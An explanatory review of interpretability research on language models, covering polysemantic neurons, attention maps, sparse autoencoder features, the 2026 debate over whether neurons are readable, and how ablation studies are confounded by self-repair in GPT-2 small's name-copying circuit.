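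For example, suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on recipes, 8 on court rulings and 7 on small talk. Its ten strongest examples would all be recipes in a collection of cookbooks, rulings in legal records and small talk in novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several data sets, which would expose the problem here if each were examined separately. If the data sets were merged, the ten strongest examples would all be recipes again. Ten sentences out of 58,645 are also only about one in 6,000, and they leave out all the neuron's weaker activations.

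Some neurons may be less prone to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies next-token neurons, which raise the score of one specific next token, and argues that this makes their behaviour more consistent across contexts. The top prompts for these neurons came from at least two different parts of a large text collection. The study also paired the neurons with attention heads. Removing the paired head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active, so the head partly explains when the neuron matters.

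*NeuronScope* (2026) gives each neuron several descriptions, one for each pattern it finds among the neuron's strong activations. In three open models, these descriptions matched the neurons' real activations better than single descriptions did. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post, instead compares a neuron's activations across prompts that differ only slightly, which may make neurons that look polysemantic on one prompt easier to interpret. Changing the 100 neurons that its score ranked highest, out of 239,616, moved a logit by 11.06 and flipped the model's prediction, while changing random neurons moved it by 0.05. This is good evidence for the ranking, but the effect came from changing a hundred neurons together.

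### Where a head looks and what it passes on

Attention maps don't directly show which words a model relies on, because a head's output depends on the vectors it collects as well as on its attention weights. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one word, whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on another, whose vector has length 5. The first word's contribution has length 0.09 and the second's has length 0.5, so the word with the larger weight contributes less. The map also can't show what later components do with either contribution.

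In 2019, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* started a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with one layer of attention on top. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They could also find very different attention weights that led to almost the same prediction with the rest of the network fixed. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither can be taken as the reason for it.

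Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that choosing new attention weights separately for every input gives the critic too much freedom, because a network learns its weights together with everything else. They instead trained complete alternative models that had to produce their unusual attention weights by a consistent rule. They also gave the original and alternative weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped that model more, so they contained real information about the task. On some data sets, though, a model that attended equally to every word did about as well, so the attention map explains very little in those cases.

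The two papers partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace show that an attention map cannot be treated as the only possible explanation of a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter defend it as one plausible explanation that researchers still have to test. Treating the map as the only explanation is even harder to defend in transformers, because a head may attend to a position for information that an earlier head put there, as induction heads do.

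### Features that split and absorb one another

Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the features that neurons mix. But their penalty for using many features also affects which features they learn.

One result is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of the word "short" as (0, 1). At "short", the activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so its penalty is 2. If it instead learns a feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can rebuild the activation at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. The "starts with S" feature then responds to "sand" and "sing" but not to "short", and a researcher could not tell this from its top examples.

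Features also split when researchers give an SAE a longer list. A single feature for French may become separate ones for French names, French verbs and French web pages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues showed that neither a short list nor a long one gives the right set of features. Larger SAEs captured information that smaller ones missed, but many of their features could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and fame. Features also depend on the random starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose reported the same year that two SAEs trained on the same Llama-3-8B activations from different starting points, with 131,000 features each, shared only about 30% of them.

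A second language model can often describe these features well, but high scores for readable descriptions and accurate reconstruction aren't enough to show that the features belong to a learned computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on both measures as those from trained models. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. They take their title from a brain-scan experiment in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit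 alternatives.

Practical tests have not rescued SAEs either. Potts, in *Methodological disaster zone*, notes that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models. And an SAE assumes that an activation is a sum of separate features, which is only approximately true. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested this with words that belong to more than one class, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They split the average vector for a word in a class into four parts:

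word in class = overall average + word + class + interaction

As an example with single numbers, let "walk" be 2 as a noun and 6 as a verb, and let "talk" be 1 as a noun and 3 as a verb. The overall average is 3, "walk" adds 1 and being a verb adds 1.5, so the sum predicts 5.5 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 6, so the interaction is 0.5. Houghton and colleagues found such interactions in all six language models they tested, and the interactions grew across the layers. Part of the information about a word's class was in the interaction, which a general "verb" feature would miss. A larger SAE could add a feature for "walk as a verb", but this would repeat the splitting problem.

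Small networks trained on artificial languages showed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs even when the language contained none, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, about half a percent of the representation in the widest networks, but it shows that a nonlinear network can tie a word to its class even when the language doesn't require it.

### The case that neurons were readable all along

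Cammarata, who had helped establish the case against neurons as units of explanation, withdrew much of it on 15 October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata (2026) calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. It begins with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that supplied the field's standard examples. The most famous was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that it responds to a V shape common to both.

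Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons in a form that later neurons could recover. On a second look, no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

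The essay also reports a new experiment on InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer used to be readable, but 99–100% were after standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the unrelated features you would expect if lack of space forced networks to mix them.

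In this account, apparently random mixing is mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then extends to others, each related to the one before. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

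For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models have a gate. With x for the vector the neuron receives, and g and u for two learned directions:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can add or subtract its output vector. Cammarata calls these two sides poles and judges them separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also started an OpenAI project that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

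The jump from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations come just before the word "boat", and the tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. These corrections are sensible, but a generous reader can connect almost any two topics, so percentages based on such judgements need a test that does not depend on the reader.

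A clean image network with an improved architecture does not prove that the old network was clean, although Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that its least readable neurons also responded to neighbouring topics. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

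In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how a model could have both superposition and readable neurons. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is much tighter, but not among the neurons. She argues that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She cites a weight-decomposition method that found fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are neurons. Her argument is about what training should favour, and she presents it as her current belief.

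### Removing 92 percent of the activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published the measurements on 10 November in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router chooses a few of them for every token, and one shared expert always runs.

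To test how many activations matter, they first kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, in each layer and at each token, and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert intact. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.00, it would have risen to 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would have dropped from 13.5% to 12.8%. This small average increase can still hide rare, large failures. If the whole increase in this example fell on one token in a hundred, the right token's probability there would fall by a factor of more than 300.

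Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A judge model used these descriptions in several tests, three of which produced the paper's main results.

| Test | Result | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token | Undoes 73% of the damage from removing the neuron | The most damage that could be undone |
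| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger than any activation found before | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. A description that mentions Colorado will distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones, but might not distinguish them from passages about Utah. The simulation is more demanding, because the simulated activations have to replace the real ones inside the model and have a similar effect. Its score is the share of the recoverable damage that the simulation undoes. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be undone, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation undid about 5.8 units. The score covers only strong activations, which is defensible because most of a neuron's influence lies in roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range.

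The third test partly addresses the BERT illusion, because predictions based on the description were correct for texts outside the corpus. But the test can only confirm what the description mentions. The recipe neuron from earlier would respond strongly to a newly written recipe, and the test would not show that it also responds to court rulings.

Goodfire published both the essay and the paper. The company sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are readable. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

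Support from outside Goodfire therefore matters more. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as SAE features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributes "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about the writer of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and its automatic description doesn't mention John, but its output does the same thing in both cases.

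Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different things to different texts by switching sign, so this does not show that each neuron has one meaning. They read the outputs with the J-lens, so the finding is also limited to single-token concepts.

Single neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used them to detect harmful text without training. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

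### How many neurons, and on which texts

The first objections were about the essay's tone as much as its content. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives several researchers' views. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reports his objection that it stretches the word "readable" too far. These objections came before the November paper, which partly answers Potts. The paper does little to answer Hilton, because describing when a neuron fires falls far short of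 explaining what the model computes.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, went after the numbers. The post repeats the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixes the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and asks how many neurons a model has to keep at each token. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number rose.

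| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers the share needed to 12%. The model is sparse by either count, though both shares are higher than the headline 7.8%.

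inneratom-ai also found that much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons can come from the router. If a router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the neurons in that expert look specialised whatever they do. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

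The choice of texts is another weak point, as it was for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but argues that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These texts matter most for safety, and a neuron's activity on ordinary prose may be a poor guide to its activity on them.

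### A neuron's role depends on other components

To work out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The Goodfire studies seem to contradict the idea that single components explain little, but this method explains a neuron through its interactions with other neurons.

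One neuron activates mainly for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. An activation of 6 at some token doesn't show which of the two the neuron is responding to. Its connections can, because different neurons drive the activation in each case. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and they include case studies of how the model uses other components to resolve the ambiguity. In this work, a neuron is a unit much like a word in a sentence, with a small set of meanings and neighbours that determine which one applies.

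Researchers disagree about which units to connect. Cammarata wants them to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, while defenders of SAEs think the network must first be translated into learned features. The evidence has moved towards neurons, at least for MLP layers. The evidence for neurons is weaker in the residual stream, where superposition remains plausible. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

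Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret each one, but none of them held the fact alone.

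## Removing one component while others compensate

When many neurons contribute to recalling a fact, removing one may barely change the answer because the others are enough without it. Removal can therefore understate a part's importance, and in other cases it can overstate it. Two toy models show both errors. Each has two parts, a and b, and scores 1 point when intact. The table shows how many points each removal takes away.

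| Removed | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters in the model where either is enough. In the model where both are needed, the same researcher will credit each part with the whole point. The interaction measures how far the separate removals mislead:

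I(a, b) = effect(a and b) − effect(a) − effect(b)

The interaction between two parts is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each one alone. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 when either part is enough, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are needed. The two heads that copied "Quell" had a negative interaction because the copying needs both. An interaction of zero means that the effect of removing both parts equals the sum of the separate effects.

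With three parts, the formula also has to account for the pairs:

I(a, b, c) = effect(a, b and c) − effect(a and b) − effect(a and c) − effect(b and c) + effect(a) + effect(b) + effect(c)

If any one of three parts is enough, removing one or two of them has no effect, and removing all three has an effect of 1. Every pair has an interaction of 0, while the three together have an interaction of 1, so a researcher who tested every pair would find no effect. Interactions in larger sets are calculated with the same pattern of alternating signs, and the effect of removing a set equals the sum of the single effects and the interactions of all the groups inside it. Measuring them all soon becomes impractical, since even eleven parts form 2,047 non-empty subsets.

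Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, and nothing else affects it. Removing one head lowers the difference by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is zero. But the probability of the right name falls from 98% to 88% when one head is removed and to 50% when both are. The joint drop of 48 percentage points is 28 more than the sum of the two separate drops, even though the heads work independently. This interaction comes entirely from the softmax function.

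### How GPT-2 small fills in a name

The best-known example of compensation comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, usually does. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang and colleagues worked out how the model does this and sorted the heads involved into seven classes.

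| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record at each position which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
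| Name movers | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Attend to the same name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | Contribute little in an ordinary run, and much more once researchers remove the name movers |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. In the intact model, the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one averaged 2.57. Setting the output of the three main name movers to zero lowered this difference by only 0.28, although those heads had directly contributed 2.52. The next table shows how much each group of heads directly favoured the right name.

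| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

So the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from a group of heads, including the negative name movers, whose combined effect had favoured the wrong name while the name movers were present.

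The joint removals show the interaction.

| Removed | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If each group counts as one part, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. For a random set of the same size, the combined effect is roughly the sum of the separate effects. But even without these eleven heads, about half of the original logit difference remains, so other parts of the model must also favour the right name.

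### The Hydra effect and other early findings

Compensation also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, and found that later layers partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones, though researchers now usually call it self-repair. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token.

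Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair across several model families in 2024 and found at least two mechanisms. One is layer normalisation, which divides every component's contribution by a shared factor. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the logit difference, the rest of the model contributes 3, and the factor is 1. If removing the head also shrinks the factor to 0.9, the difference falls from 5 to 3.3 instead of 3. Another mechanism is that a few neurons in late layers reduce the effect of an earlier head, and do so less once the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

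Around the same time, McDougall and colleagues explained one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10. It lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, if that token occurred earlier in the text. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", this head lowers its score by less.

Models can also recover from damage to the prompt rather than to their components. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small ten-layer model on number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. When they removed all eight heads in a single layer, the model's accuracy stayed about the same on average across the layers they tried. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular layer's heads, though the average could hide one layer that matters.

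### Finding heads that matter only after a removal

Gong and colleagues turned self-repair into a search method, conditional co-ablation. A researcher first chooses a set S of heads, here the three name movers. The method then tests each of the other 141 heads, u, in three steps:

1. Remove u from the intact model and record how every logit changes.
2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and record the further change.
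3. Work out the size of each change and take the difference.

score(u) = size of the change with S removed − size of the change with S present

The size of a change in the logits is its variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their logits change by +1 and −1. The weighted average change is 0.6, and the size is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. Adding the same number to every logit has a size of zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method averages these sizes over its prompts.

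A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. If its effect on the logits changes, the change equals the sum of all interactions between u and members of S. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The method obtains their sum from 283 evaluations of the model, without measuring any of them separately. Measuring just the interactions with single name movers would take 567 evaluations.

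To show why the second condition is needed, Gong and colleagues construct a model with this output:

output = q + (1 − q) · b

Here q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is removed, and b is the activation of a backup, which is 1 unless the backup is removed. Another head, n, also has an activation of 1 but never affects the output. In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. The backup and the irrelevant head therefore have the same activation, a gradient of zero and a removal effect of zero, so any score computed from these three measurements is the same for both. Once S is removed, the output equals b. Removing the backup as well then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

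In GPT-2 small, the researchers tested whether conditional co-ablation could find the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented. They report the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for probes. If each backup is paired with each of the 133 other heads, the AUC is the share of those 1,064 pairs in which the method ranks the backup higher. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.941, or about 1,001 pairs ordered correctly. The best standard attribution score from the intact model, a gradient-based estimate, reached 0.665, or about 708 pairs.

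Four of the top eight heads in the ranking were on the documented list of backups, as were about six of the top twenty. Some of the others may also compensate, since nobody has shown that the list is complete.

The comparison also favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and watching which heads responded. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list, without removing any heads, of those that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Five heads qualified, three of them from the original list. Conditional co-ablation identified these five with an AUC of 0.983, while removing heads one at a time gave 0.444.

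Two further tests support the result. When the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage they do, the AUC for the documented backups fell to about 0.40. The method therefore responds to which heads are missing, not just to damage in general. The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs, so they could not react. Holding the backups fixed lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, and holding the method's own top eight heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.90.

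However, the proof covers only scores based on a head's activation, gradient and single removal. Someone who already knows what name movers do can find their backups in other ways, without removing anything. The documented backups attend to the right name almost six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by this attention alone gives an AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives 0.93.

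Evidence from beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests with four kinds of heads, the rank correlation between a head's score and how much it repaired averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In eight other models, the researchers removed the four main induction heads together with ten more picked by the method. This always did more damage than removing the four with ten random heads, but slightly less on average than removing them with ten heads picked by a gradient-based score from the intact model.

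### Opposition that was there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair is mostly an artifact of the experiment. On their account, some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition fades, and the resulting rise in the score looks like repair.

Testing this requires weakening a signal gradually, because a full removal shows only one point. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail, such as the city in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". If m is the average of a neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself, then:

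activation at dose λ = m − (λ/2) Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

| Dose λ | Activation on the true statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6 | Intact model |
| 0 | 4 | No information about which statement it is |
| −1 | 2 | Value from the false statement |
| −2 | 0 | What a researcher gets by setting the neuron to zero |

In this example, setting the neuron to zero, which is the usual way of removing it, pushes the model further towards "false" than a false statement would, so it does more than remove the neuron's signal. Zero falls at different points on the scale for different pairs, so the size of the push varies between prompts and the researcher doesn't choose it.

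At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later components contributed to the verdict. They replaced a component's activation with its value on the partner statement, at the matching dose, and recorded how much the lead of the right answer fell. They call this contribution E and propose a linear law for doses between −1 and +1:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0, and γ describes how the contribution changes with the signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is −0.33 − 0.73λ. Its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. The neuron therefore counts against the right answer both in the intact model and at dose 0, but less strongly at dose 0, where the signal is gone. A researcher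 who compared only these two doses would see the contribution rise by 0.73 and might wrongly report that the neuron had started to favor the right answer.

Of 81 later components that the intervention could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though this ratio reflects the researchers' choice to study components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. But any smooth curve would do well at these in-between doses, and a quadratic fitted them better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not single out a straight line. At doses beyond −1, the responses level off and a straight line no longer fits.

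The signal that they weakened came from one neuron in Llama-3-8B and two in each of the other models. Swapping these neurons' activations for those from the partner statement reduced the lead of the right answer by 53–57%, so the researchers write that the neurons carry more than half of the verdict. The share is smaller when measured against a swap of every activation in the model. In Llama, swapping the one neuron lowered the lead, summed over the true and the false statement, from 7.78 to 3.67. Swapping every activation would have reversed it to −7.78, so the neuron accounts for 26% of that larger change, which is still a lot for one neuron among hundreds of thousands.

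Ahmad and colleagues then dosed two of the name movers in the IOI circuit. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. The other negative name mover, head 10 in layer 11, had a curved response, which became almost straight when the researchers also controlled head 7. The curve apparently arose because head 10 had been responding to the name movers largely through head 7.

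### What would decide between the two accounts

A straight line with a negative slope doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a dormant backup, because either can produce one. In the model from Gong and colleagues' proof, the output is 1 with the backup and q without it, so the backup contributes 1 − q, which falls linearly as the main signal grows. The backup therefore counts as a counterweight under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, even though it never opposes anything.

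A component's contribution in the intact model better shows whether it is an opponent or a backup. Removing an opponent should improve the answer, while removing a backup should change nothing or make the answer slightly worse. By this standard, GPT-2 small has both. The eight documented backups support the right name even in the intact model, where removing them together makes the answer worse by 0.30. Head 7 in layer 10 lowers that name's score, but does so less when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues are right that compensation can happen without anything switching on, but weakened opposition does not explain the documented backups.

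The accounts also differ on when a response should begin. The output of a reserve that switches on would stay flat until much of the signal was gone, while a counterweight would respond to the smallest reduction. When Gong and colleagues turned down the name movers in steps of 25%, the output of the backups grew by between 3.6% and 3.9% of its original size at every step. This even growth is consistent with a proportional response but doesn't establish one, because it is an average over eight heads. If four heads switched on abruptly, one at each step, the average could rise just as evenly. Both studies also average over prompts, which could hide sudden changes too. A better test would measure one head on one prompt while the signal is reduced in many small steps.

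A comparison of the two accounts would also have to use the same intervention for both. Gong and colleagues present head 6 in layer 10 as a typical dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they set three name movers to zero. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in the same head, but they dosed only two name movers and measured total rather than direct effects. They counted the third name mover, which Gong and colleagues had removed, as one of their seven counterweights.

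Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, estimate how much each mechanism contributes on the IOI task. They split the damage from removing heads as follows:

damage at the output = direct contribution lost − suppression released − response of other components − effect of normalisation

GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, made up 0.97 of the loss in the logit difference after its ten most important name-moving heads were removed. Of that 0.97, 0.32 came from reduced suppression of the answer, 0.51 from other components, and 0.14 from normalisation. The 0.51 is the sum of the changes in all other heads and MLP layers, some of which may also have been suppressing the answer, so reduced suppression could account for more than 0.32.

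Self-repair may matter less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the remaining components made up 0.55, leaving the logit difference slightly higher than before the removal. In the largest, with 12 billion, they made up only about 0.12. One reason is that suppression heads had reduced the logit difference by 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to lift. A second model family showed the same trend. If it holds for other tasks, experiments on GPT-2 small overstate how misleading single removals are in the models people use today.

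The result also matters in practice because companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. When the researchers crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. A larger model might not compensate as much.

### Searching for the most important set

Conditional co-ablation requires a researcher to specify the first set of heads. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, instead look for the set of a given size that most affects a behaviour when its components are changed together. In one example, about gender bias, they give the model "The technician told the customer that she" and replace the outputs of selected components with those from the same sentence ending in "he". They then measure how the balance shifts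 between a stereotypical continuation, in which the woman is the customer, and one in which she is the technician.

Testing every set of components is impractical because there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Two common shortcuts are top-k search, which tests each component alone and takes the k best, and greedy search, which adds one component at a time and retests the remaining ones after each addition. Choosing ten of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium takes 384 tests with top-k search and 3,795 with greedy search. Both methods can miss two components that back each other up, because each scores zero when tested alone.

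Yan and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice for each component with a number m between 0 and 1:

output = (1 − m) · the component's own output + m · its output on the changed sentence

They adjust all these numbers at once by following the gradient, while a growing penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1 and limits how many can stay above 0. On GPT-2 medium and a test of gender bias, this method was 1.76 times as fast as the top-k search and 229 times as fast as the greedy one. Its sets had a larger effect than those from top-k and almost as large an effect as those from the greedy search. The method still can't guarantee the best set. If the search starts from the intact model and either of two parts is enough on its own, the gradient for both is zero, as in the proof by Gong and colleagues.

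The researchers also mapped how pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small interact, and found some joint effects larger and others smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They take this as evidence against methods that add up separate effects. However, they measure gender bias as the relative change in a ratio, which can show an interaction even when components act independently. If two heads each independently multiply the ratio by 1.5, each has an effect of 0.5, but their joint effect is 1.25, more than the sum of 1. On a logarithmic scale, the joint effect would equal the sum.

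### Lesions made of many heads

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke. The models had to retell Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained mainly on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers then sorted the answers into categories, which included Broca's aphasia (short, broken phrases), Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little content), and output that was merely scrambled.

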